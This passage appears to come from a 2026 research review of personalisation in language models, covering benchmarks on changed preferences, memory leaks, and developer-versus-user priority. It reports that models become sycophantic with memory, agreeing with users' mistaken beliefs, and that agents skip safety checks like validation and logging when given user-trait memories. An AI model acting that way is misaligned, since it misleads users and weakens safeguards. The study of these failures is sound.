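The simpler task is to follow a preference that came up earlier in a long history and still holds. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented users. Some users stated a preference outright or mentioned it in passing. Others hinted at it, for example by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. Still others revealed it over several conversations, for example by trying a gym, giving up and then joining a dance class. The researchers added unrelated conversation to make histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. The model then answered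 an open question, such as how to stay active, and a model judge graded the answer.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse as the conversation history grew longer and the hints about the user's preferences became less direct. With 142,000 tokens of history, they also did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came between the hints and the question. Some other models declined little, possibly because they made little use of preferences in the first place.

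Adding one sentence that asked the model to recall the user's preferences helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieval, which searches the history for the passages most similar to the question and repeats them in the prompt. Retrieval helped most when the history was too long for a model to search reliably by itself. Mem0, a commercial tool that extracts facts from conversations and stores them, worked better than retrieval when users only hinted at a preference. Qwen3-235B scored 4.29 out of 5 with Mem0 and 3.70 with retrieval for awareness of preferences that emerged over several conversations, but about 4.5 with either when the user had stated the preference outright.

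### When the user announces a change

A changed preference is harder to follow because the old one is still in the history. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of explicit updates to the same item and asked for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right item. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

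Newer models still fail when updates depend on one another. In logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the final state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. However, nine of Claude's responses hit the length limit. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt gave the final state, so the difficulty was in working through the updates.

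When a model answers with an outdated value, the current one is often still available inside it. When Qwen2.5-7B made this mistake on updated preferences, a simple classifier applied to its hidden state gave the current value an average probability of 85%. The model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, favored the old values. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most such errors in several families of models.

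A memory tool can avoid this competition by overwriting the old entry. *TEPA* (2026) tested this on plainly stated facts. A memory that replaced old entries answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for one that kept both versions. But the tool first has to detect that the new information replaces the old, which is easy only when the user says so.

### A change the user only implies

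*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in preference that users don't announce. One simulated user likes philosophical discussion in the Socratic style, in which the assistant answers largely by asking questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but doesn't say so. If she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a Socratic reply would follow a stated preference that she no longer holds.

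Real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed, so the researchers used a program to set each user's preferences and decide when they would change. Language models then wrote six months of conversation to match. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and any change affected two to five related preferences. A short conversation mentioned the event but not the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes revealed them. The benchmark has 360 users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens.

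Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies to the user's latest message, and the replies differ in how they handle one preference. In about 59% of the questions, that preference has changed. If the old preference came up in the history, one of the wrong replies fits it. For example, a restaurant owner liked comforting stories after a breakup but came to prefer step-by-step plans after several events in her life. The day before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while the outdated one tells a story in which she walks toward City Hall. The other three offer questions to reflect on, quick tips or sympathy.

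The researchers tested 25 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

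A smaller test used newer models and 200 questions about changed preferences. In one condition, the model received only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another, the user also stated the change in one added sentence. The table shows how often each model chose the correct reply and the outdated one, as percentages of all its answers.

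| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, outdated | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, but the added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. These results only partly support the conclusion Li, Paranjape and colleagues draw, that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate capabilities and that current models lack the second.

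### What the filter does to the scores

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions about preferences without knowing the user. When Guo, Li and colleagues removed the conversation from their multiple-choice questions, a model chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It may have picked the option that looked different from the others.

To prevent this, HorizonBench kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without the full history, which was 9.4% of the candidates. A model that ignored the history and tended to choose the same replies as those five would score close to zero, so the 20% expected from random guessing is not a useful baseline. GPT-5 also scored below 20% on unchanged preferences, at 15.4%. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

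The filter applied to both changed and unchanged preferences, so it doesn't obviously explain the 2.7-point gap between them. But that gap is small compared with the models' 72% error rate on unchanged preferences. Raising accuracy on changed preferences to the same level as on unchanged ones would have increased overall accuracy by less than two points.

Most of the errors must therefore have other causes. A model may fail to find the preference in the history, or to recognise which reply expresses it. In a separate check, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read one reply at a time and chose which of the question's five possible preferences it was meant to express. Each matched the benchmark's label for only about 82% of the replies.

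### How strongly the old preference attracts errors

The high rate of outdated choices comes mainly from the material generated by o3, one of three language models that wrote the benchmark's conversations and questions. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of the errors on o3's material, compared with 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. On the questions from Claude and Gemini, which make up more than three quarters of the total, the outdated reply accounted for about as many errors as any other wrong reply.

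Repetition doesn't explain the errors either. If models followed whichever preference came up most often, they should do better when the new preference comes up more often than the old one. But in the histories from Claude Sonnet 4.5, average accuracy on changed preferences was 21.5% when the new preference came up more often and 29.2% when the old one did. The histories from o3 showed the same pattern. In those from Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was slightly higher when the new preference came up more often.

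Other results suggest a stronger tendency to follow the old preference. In a version with shorter histories, where the preference had last come up within two weeks of the question, 47.7% of the errors were outdated replies. In the 200-question test that included only the relevant conversations, outdated replies made up 52% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 56% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

The multiple-choice format may also make the problem look smaller than it is. On a different benchmark, Guo, Fang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But 82.1% of its wrong answers reflected an old preference when it wrote the answer, compared with 29.4% when it chose. If other models behave similarly, the 29.2% in HorizonBench could understate how often users would get an outdated reply in ordinary conversation.

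The improvement from the added sentence is also hard to interpret. The sentence named the preference and its new value, so it told the model which feature of the replies to look at as well as what had changed. A similar sentence about an unchanged preference might have helped just as much, but the researchers didn't report testing one. They did test an irrelevant sentence in the same place, in which the user mentioned clearing out an email inbox after the event. This made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, almost half the gain from the informative sentence on the same questions. The reminder of the event may have been enough to help Gemini 4 Argon, although a gain of that size could also be chance. The evidence that the model failed to infer the change is therefore much stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon.

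### Why retrieval and memory tools did not help

Retrieval helped with fixed preferences because a question about exercise resembles an earlier remark about treadmills. But a question about being respected or liked has little in common with the news that someone has become a chief executive, and more in common with old philosophical discussions, which point to the Socratic style.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns of conversation, chosen by matching keywords, comparing embeddings or taking the most recent. Every method lowered accuracy for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than random selection did (22.1%).

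The newer models did no better when given exactly the relevant conversations, so better retrieval alone would not have solved the problem. The model still has to infer what the retrieved passages imply.

Memory tools have the added difficulty of deciding what to record before they know the question. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. The researchers also told the newer models to write up to 400 words of notes from the relevant conversations, recording any changed preferences and the reasons, and then answer from the notes alone. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. If the notes record that the user became a chief executive but not how she likes to discuss ideas, the model can't connect the two later.

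### When the old preference is the better guess

People promoted to chief executive can still enjoy Socratic discussion, and some probably enjoy it more than before. Whether a model should drop the old preference depends on how often such events change what people want.

To estimate how often new experiences change people's preferences, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and used a seven-point scale to rate six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 experiences changed preferences (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%).

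In those events, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved that far. The chance that a given rating did so as part of such a change was therefore about 0.175 × 2.61/6, or 8%. This leaves out events in which only one rating, or all six, moved that far. Even so, someone who knew only that an event had happened would usually do better to assume that a given preference had not changed much. A model that assumes this will do badly on HorizonBench, where most questions concern changed preferences.

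The 17.5% depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 69.6% if a move of one point were enough, 45.7% for two points and 6.6% for four. Small shifts are common, and a model could reasonably respond to one by adjusting its style a little. In the benchmark, however, the model can only choose between clearly different replies and can't ask the user questions.

The events in the study may not represent life events in general. A new experience planned for the next two weeks is probably a smaller change than becoming a chief executive, so larger events might change preferences more often. But ratings can drift even when nothing has happened, and the 17.5% isn't adjusted for that. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

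Records of real behavior also suggest that preferences are fairly stable over short periods. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in 30 days of social-media activity. Users kept returning to the same interest in 77% of them, while 13% faded and 8% were new and growing. However, the data pools the activity of about ten similar people to protect their privacy, which could smooth out individual changes.

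Writing may shift more over time. *WASP* (2026) used different parts of a person's past reviews or abstracts to predict their later texts. The most recent texts were the most useful, but even the oldest worked better than another person's. The oldest texts' advantage over another person's was about half as large as the recent texts' advantage in one dataset, and less than a tenth as large in the other.

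Li, Paranjape and colleagues have some evidence that the life events in HorizonBench point to particular new preferences. Three annotators judged each of 60 changes, and the majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of cases, against 20% for guessing. But the annotators had much more help than the models. They saw the user's profile, the preference in question, its earlier value and the user's messages about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. They didn't have to find the event among some 160 conversations or realise that it mattered for this preference. Seeing one event paired with one preference may also have hinted that the preference had changed.

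The annotators could usually guess the new preference when they knew where to look, but this doesn't show that people would notice the change unprompted. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%, so at least one recent model can handle most of the clear cases.

### Changes that rule out the old answer

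The argument for keeping the old preference is much weaker when new information shows that the user can no longer act on it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg. A model that then suggests a cycling route has clearly made a mistake, even if people's preferences are usually stable.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each tested with three types of prompt. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, and tests whether the model takes the change into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

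Results depended heavily on the form of the question. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, took it into account in 71% of ordinary requests, and challenged the outdated assumption in only 30% of the questions that contained one. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling, the scores were lower, at 69%, 55% and 14%. Some failures to challenge an assumption may be defensible, since a user who says they ride every day may know something that isn't in the history.

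Most of the memory tools in the study scored below 10%, although they often stored the new information. LightMem, for example, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old information or assumed it was true. But when LightMem processed new information alongside the old entry, it identified the entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

Chao and colleagues therefore built a memory that checks old entries whenever new information arrives, including entries about related parts of the user's life, and marks those that no longer hold. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated information and rejecting questions that assumed it. The system was worse at using the new information, scoring only 32% on ordinary requests involving direct changes and 43% on those involving indirect ones.

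*PersonaMem-v3* also found that revising notes can help. Its test of changing preferences includes interests that have since expired, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% when it read the full history and 79.9% when it used notes that it had edited, merged and deleted while reading the history in order. With Mem0, it scored 56.9% and relied on an outdated preference in 51.4% of cases. Notes did better here than in HorizonBench, perhaps because a model can tell from the user's activity that an interest has faded and doesn't have to infer a new preference from a single event.

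A memory that discards old information too readily would cause the opposite problem. Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so the benchmark can't measure how often the new system would stop suggesting cycling routes to someone who had only sprained a wrist and recovered.

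## When should a model not adapt to the user?

Even a fact about the user that is true and up to date can make an answer worse. A model can go wrong in four ways:

- It uses a preference where it is irrelevant. A user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the model explains it through recipes.
- It raises a private fact in the wrong setting. Someone asks for a hotel, and the answer mentions their interest in facial surgery.
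- It bends facts or judgements toward the user's beliefs. A user thinks chicken is safe to eat pink if it is fresh, and the model agrees.
- It obeys the user when someone else's instruction has priority. A recipe site's developer allows only quick meals, but the model gives a user a slow roast.

The recipes and the remark about surgery are failures of instruction sensitivity, because the output changes even though the user doesn't want anything different. The other two cases are harder, because the user may want exactly what the model provides. A more responsive model would make these two mistakes more often.

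### Facts that have nothing to do with the request

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) has 1,700 test questions for 20 users, based on long conversations between pairs of people. Of the questions, 318 concern topics outside the user's interests, 100 seem related to an interest but aren't about it, and 400 test sycophancy. The remaining 882 test repetition. The model gets different questions about the same interest, and the benchmark measures how similar its answers are.

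Across six models combined with four memory systems, overall scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. Part of this drop is automatic, since a model without memory can't bring up the user's hobbies. Some repetition is also reasonable when every answer has to suit the same person, but a score of 38 is still poor.

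The memory systems contributed to the problem by returning stored facts even when none were relevant. The models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention per token as the question.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 200 questions where facts from one part of a user's life could leak into another. Each model answered every question three times, and a model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for improper influence. A model failed a question if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

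These rates don't show how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures became two to twelve times rarer. Leaks therefore seem to depend on some apparent connection between the memory and the question.

Another 100 questions required the model to use a memory. GPT-4o leaked memories in only 13% of the first set but failed to use the necessary memory properly in 53% of the second, so its low leak rate may partly reflect a tendency to ignore memories. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the first set and 2% of the second, which shows that a model can usually avoid leaks and still use memories when it needs them.

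An irrelevant trait can also affect an agent's actions. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of traits such as impatience, then technical tasks with safety settings, such as whether to validate a change or keep a log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strayed from the proper settings in 23% of the 105 tasks without memory and in 77% to 91% with it, depending on the memory system. A user's preference for short answers doesn't imply that they want fewer safety checks.

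### Private facts in the wrong setting

A user may not want a model to mention a private fact, even when it is relevant to the answer. For example, a user who has lost a job may appreciate cheaper hotel suggestions but not a reminder of the job loss. *PersonaMem-v3* tests this by placing a sensitive event, such as a miscarriage or a divorce, in a user's history. The model then has to answer an ordinary question without mentioning the event.

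Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full history. GPT-5.5 scored 64.2% and Gemini scored 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history as files and scored 73.1% and 77.3%. Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers, but in 6.5% when it worked from notes it had written about the user.

Across three tests of restraint, notes raised Gemini's average score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%. Gemini seems to show less restraint when it sees the original posts. Adding 40 sensitive posts back alongside its notes lowered its score by 5.5 points, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. Gemini's improvement didn't come from writing especially discreet notes, because it did even better with GPT-5.5's notes, while GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's.

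Restraint is even harder when the model decides whether to start a conversation. In another test, an agent reviewed the user's recent activity and decided whether to send a message. When the activity included a sensitive event, the agent should have stayed silent, but it did so only 32% to 64% of the time, depending on the set-up.

### Agreeing with what the user believes

*PersistBench* also has 200 questions that call for an objective answer even though the user's memories contain a relevant belief or claim to expertise. The median failure rate was about 98%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. These figures are inflated because a question counts as failed if any one of three answers is bad. If GPT-5.2's answers failed independently, about 26% of its single answers would have failed. If the failures clustered in certain questions, that rate would be between 26% and 59%.

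Zhang and colleagues asked six models the same 200 questions, using memory systems that select which memories to show the model. They report an average sycophancy rate of 19.3% without memory and 37.5% to 44.9% with it, although the results in their table average 39.8% to 45.1%. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, accounts for some of the increase, but the average for the other five still roughly doubled. GPT-5.1's rate rose the least, from 2.5% to about 8%.

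The failure rate depends heavily on the method. Gemini 3 Pro failed on all 200 questions in *PersistBench*, but on only 36% to 44% of them when tested with these memory systems and a different judge. The rise from 19.3% is more informative than any single rate because the questions and judge stayed the same.

Both studies used invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 US students and a chatbot. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had blamed the poster for each one. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

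The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
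| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations but had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. This instruction may have led the models to side with the user, even though a student's taste in study tips is irrelevant to who was at fault in an argument.

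Sometimes a long context raised sycophancy even when it contained no information about the user. Unrelated conversations raised it by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's results are less certain than the others because it produced nonsense with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to leave out.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations. The students rated how closely explanations of issues such as immigration and taxes matched their own views, without knowing which ones drew on their conversations. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference, but when the model could also describe the student's politics accurately, the match was up to half a point closer on a four-point scale. The test covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. A closer match isn't always a fault, since each explanation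 covered just one possible policy and a model could reasonably choose one the student cared about.

### Reducing the mistakes without losing the benefits

The simplest remedy is to show the model only memories that closely resemble the request. As Pulipaka and colleagues made this filter stricter, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter had removed nearly everything useful. Asking another model to choose the memories cut leakage less, from 50% to 31%, but raised failures to use a needed memory only from 19% to 27%. It left sycophancy almost unchanged. This makes sense because a user's belief about a topic is relevant to a question on that topic, and the mistake is to treat that belief as evidence.

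Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The remedies that improved restraint most, by up to 20%, often reduced performance on a separate test of useful recall, by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall improved restraint by at most 6.7%.

A better filter may largely avoid this drawback. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to compare each memory with the request and give less weight to the parts that shouldn't influence the answer. The system then ranks the memories by what remains. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the score for useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

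Instructions can also help if they explain how to use a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the system prompt for five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The resulting prompt included instructions to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. With it, the models balanced restraint and useful recall better than with a prompt to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary.

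### When the developer and the user disagree

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models give a developer's instruction priority over a user's. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and also tested each pair with the positions swapped.

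The six models, all from 2024, met a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt usually helped, but the best result was still 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. The test is fairer with this sentence added, because a developer who just asks for ten sentences may be setting a default that users are free to change.

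Some of the failures were answers that met neither requirement. When an answer met exactly one, it was the system prompt's requirement 47.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 23.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figure would be 50% for a model that ignored where the requirements came from. Claude and Qwen therefore favored the user, perhaps partly because the user's message also contained the task.

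The researchers then put both requirements in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing. GPT-4o-mini followed a chief executive over an intern 70% of the time, and a view held by 90% of experts over a minority view 78% of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to social authority than to the system prompt. That holds for all three models they compared, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the intern, following the chief executive only 32% of the time. It followed the higher-standing source more than half the time only when that source was the expert consensus.

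These scores are too old to describe current models, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained finance in childish terms to users who appeared to be adults, perhaps because it deferred to the system prompt. But that prompt conflicted only with clues about the user, not with a direct instruction.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, models should look past the literal wording of a request to its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to fix a bug. The user presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should respect the user's decision.

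OpenAI and Anthropic both treat much of a model's behavior as a default that users and developers can change. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, users can override lower-level defaults, such as those for style, unless OpenAI or a developer has ruled that out. Context can also override some of these defaults without an explicit request. Anthropic lets users ask Claude for harsh feedback or crude language. They can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Developers can widen or narrow what users may change.

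When a developer's instruction seems to conflict with a user's, Anthropic wants Claude to consider what the developer probably meant. If the system prompt asks for formal English and the user writes in French, the developer may have cared about formality and never thought of French speakers. If the context doesn't make this clear, Claude might answer formally in both languages. *Control Illusion* would count that answer as a failure because it isn't entirely in English or entirely in French. That is fair if the developer has explicitly ruled out other languages, but not if the instruction is ambiguous.

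Some rules apply no matter who asks. For example, both companies forbid serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also gives users some protections that developers can't remove. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and developers can't direct it to deceive users in ways that harm them.

Neither company wants a model to change its factual claims to please someone. The Model Spec allows a model to acknowledge a user's opinion and vary its tone, but not to change its position just to agree. Under that rule, a model could use a memory profile to decide how gently to tell the students they were wrong, but it would still have to tell them.

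### How personalisation affects people

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you*, a randomised experiment on the effects of personalisation. For five days, 992 people each spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a chatbot. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In the memory group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire. People in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot knew more about them.

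Many of the changes over the five days had little to do with personalisation. With each session, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported deeper and more intimate conversations. None of these trends differed significantly between the groups, so repeated use is the more likely cause. However, everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the ratings would have changed without one.

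After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The researchers suggest that a model can feel presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon, but that can't explain the result in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording of these instructions may explain the difference. By the fifth session, the gap between the survey group and the control group had shrunk by about half.

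The number of personal details in people's messages also rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the control group, but people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of details was not quite significant.

By the end of the study, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. One possible reason is that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels less like a person than one that remembers earlier conversations. Both personalised groups, memory and survey, were less likely than the control group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

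Personalisation had no significant effect on regret about sharing information or on how creepy people found the chatbot. It also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The researchers planned the experiment to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed small ones. It lasted five days, which is too short to show what years of use might do.

### How far should adaptation go?

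One argument for deep adaptation is that a generic answer suits people whose tastes are close to the average and serves everyone else less well. *Tailored to you* mentions that personalisation can help in education and accessibility, and more broadly in serving people whose values differ. Another argument is that adaptation respects users' choices. Adults can decide for themselves whether they want blunt criticism or a risky holiday, and a model that keeps steering them back to the usual choice treats their preferences as errors.

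Critics argue that adapting to users risks making a model less truthful. Defenders say a model can adapt its manner without changing the facts, but the two are hard to separate in practice. In Jain and colleagues' study, a memory profile made three of the five models much less willing to tell users they were wrong. In earlier tests, fitting answers to a user's preferences could lower accuracy in mathematics. But the profiles had no significant effect on GPT-5.1, so knowing about the user doesn't seem to make the problem inevitable.

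On privacy, defenders can point out that users choose what to share and can be allowed to inspect and delete what a system remembers. But that choice means less if people don't notice how much they are revealing, as may have happened in the memory group of the DeepMind experiment. Using a private fact silently can also hide the reason for a suggestion, as when a model spares the user's feelings by recommending cheaper hotels without mentioning their lost job. Letting users open a record of which memories influenced an answer would partly solve this.

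The worry about reinforcement comes partly from research on recommendation systems, which can shape people's tastes as well as follow them. Jain and colleagues compare a good adviser to a therapist, who is useful partly because they offer a view the client doesn't already hold. Defenders of personalisation can reply that a model may introduce other views without hiding the user's own, and that people already choose their newspapers and friends. It is also uncertain how much personalisation changes people's minds. *Tailored to you* reviews earlier experiments, including one that found tailored political arguments only slightly more persuasive and another that found clearer effects for messages matched to people's personalities.

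Much of this disagreement goes away if users choose the style of an answer and the goals it serves, while its factual claims follow the evidence. The hardest cases are judgements that no fact can settle. The Reddit test counts an answer as sycophantic if it fails to find fault where the forum did, but the forum's verdict is a majority opinion. Someone who puts family duty above independence, for example, might reasonably reach a different conclusion about a quarrel with a parent. A model can take that value seriously and explain how it bears on the quarrel, but it should give the parent's side as much weight as it would if the parent were asking.

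## Which tests together would show that a model has this sensitivity?

Each existing evaluation covers part of instruction sensitivity. A model that ignores irrelevant facts about a user, for example, may still overlook the word "no" in "eats no pork".

| Evaluation | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variance shares (Kunievsky and Evans) | Response to intent, steadiness under rewording | Direction and size of the change, side effects, fit to one person |
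| Matched paraphrases (Yang and colleagues) | Whether an edit matters more than rewording | Whether the new answer is right, side effects, fit to one person |
| IFEval++ | Meeting requirements after rewordings and small changes | Size of the change, side effects, fit to one person |
| Steering error (Chang and colleagues) | Size of the change and side effects in rewriting | Steadiness under rewording, irrelevant facts, fit to one person |
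| *When Models Edit Too Much* | Unrequested changes to code | Changes of degree, steadiness under rewording, fit to one person |
| PrefDisco | Fit to a simulated person, accuracy | Steadiness under rewording, small changes, irrelevant facts |
| HorizonBench | Keeping up with changed preferences | Steadiness under rewording, side effects, irrelevant facts |
| PersonaMem-v3 | Changing interests, restraint with private facts | Steadiness under rewording, changes of degree, side effects |
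| PersistBench | Ignoring irrelevant memories, using relevant ones | Steadiness under rewording, changes of degree, side effects |
| *Control Illusion* | Putting a developer's instruction before a user's | Everything else in this table |

These tests use different requests, so a model could do well on all of them without showing all the abilities on the same kind of request. For example, its answers might stay consistent when quiz questions are reworded but change when requests for advice are reworded.

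### Four kinds of edit to the same request

A combined test would apply every kind of edit to the same requests. For each request, the tester decides in advance which features of the answer each edit should change. The model then answers every version many times, and the tester counts how often each feature appears. The invented figures below describe a model that passes.

| Request | Menus with pork | Menus with potatoes | Average servings of meat |
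|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a dinner for four" | 40% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Paraphrase | 42% | 58% | 4.0 |
| Adds "one of whom eats no pork" | 0% | 61% | 4.0 |
| Adds "one of whom is vegetarian" | 38% | 59% | 3.0 |
| Adds "three of whom are vegetarian" | 41% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Adds "I work at the tax office" | 39% | 60% | 4.0 |

The paraphrase and the remark about the tax office make almost no difference. Ruling out pork removes it from every menu but doesn't change the potatoes, so there is no sign of a side effect. As the number of vegetarians rises, the servings of meat fall correspondingly. These changes of degree are given as numbers because words like "slightly" are vague.

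Each edit also needs a control, such as a matched paraphrase for a small edit. When the edit adds a sentence stating an irrelevant fact, a better control is another added sentence that reveals nothing about the user. Yang and colleagues used one in their medical tests: "A family member came with me to the appointment."

The tests should include prompt edits that call for opposite answers. A model that always suggested the same vegan curry would pass when the user mentioned a guest who eats no pork or guests who are vegetarian. It would fail only when the user added something like "I've already bought pork chops".

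### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the tester scores the four parts separately: paraphrases, small changes of meaning, changes of degree, and irrelevant facts. A model that gives the same menu every time gets full marks on paraphrases and irrelevant facts and zero on the other two parts, for an average of 50%. A model that handles half the cases correctly in every part has the same average but different faults. A model that changes its menu whenever the prompt changes would pass the part on small changes of meaning if the tester checked only that something had changed.

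Four separate scores may not show how often a model passes all four parts on the same request. A model that passes each part on 90% of requests could pass all four on as many as 90% of requests, if its failures fall on the same ones, or as few as 60%, if they all fall on different ones. The tester should also report the share of requests on which the model passes every part, much as reliable@k does for different versions of a prompt.

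### A swap test for fit to the person

The combined test doesn't show whether an answer suits one person better than another, but a swap test would. In this illustration, which isn't a published benchmark, users A and B send the same request, and the model writes a response for each using the information it has about that user. Each user then scores both responses without knowing which was written for them.

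Write a for the response meant for A, b for the one meant for B, and s for a user's score. The swap score is the average amount by which the users prefer their own response:

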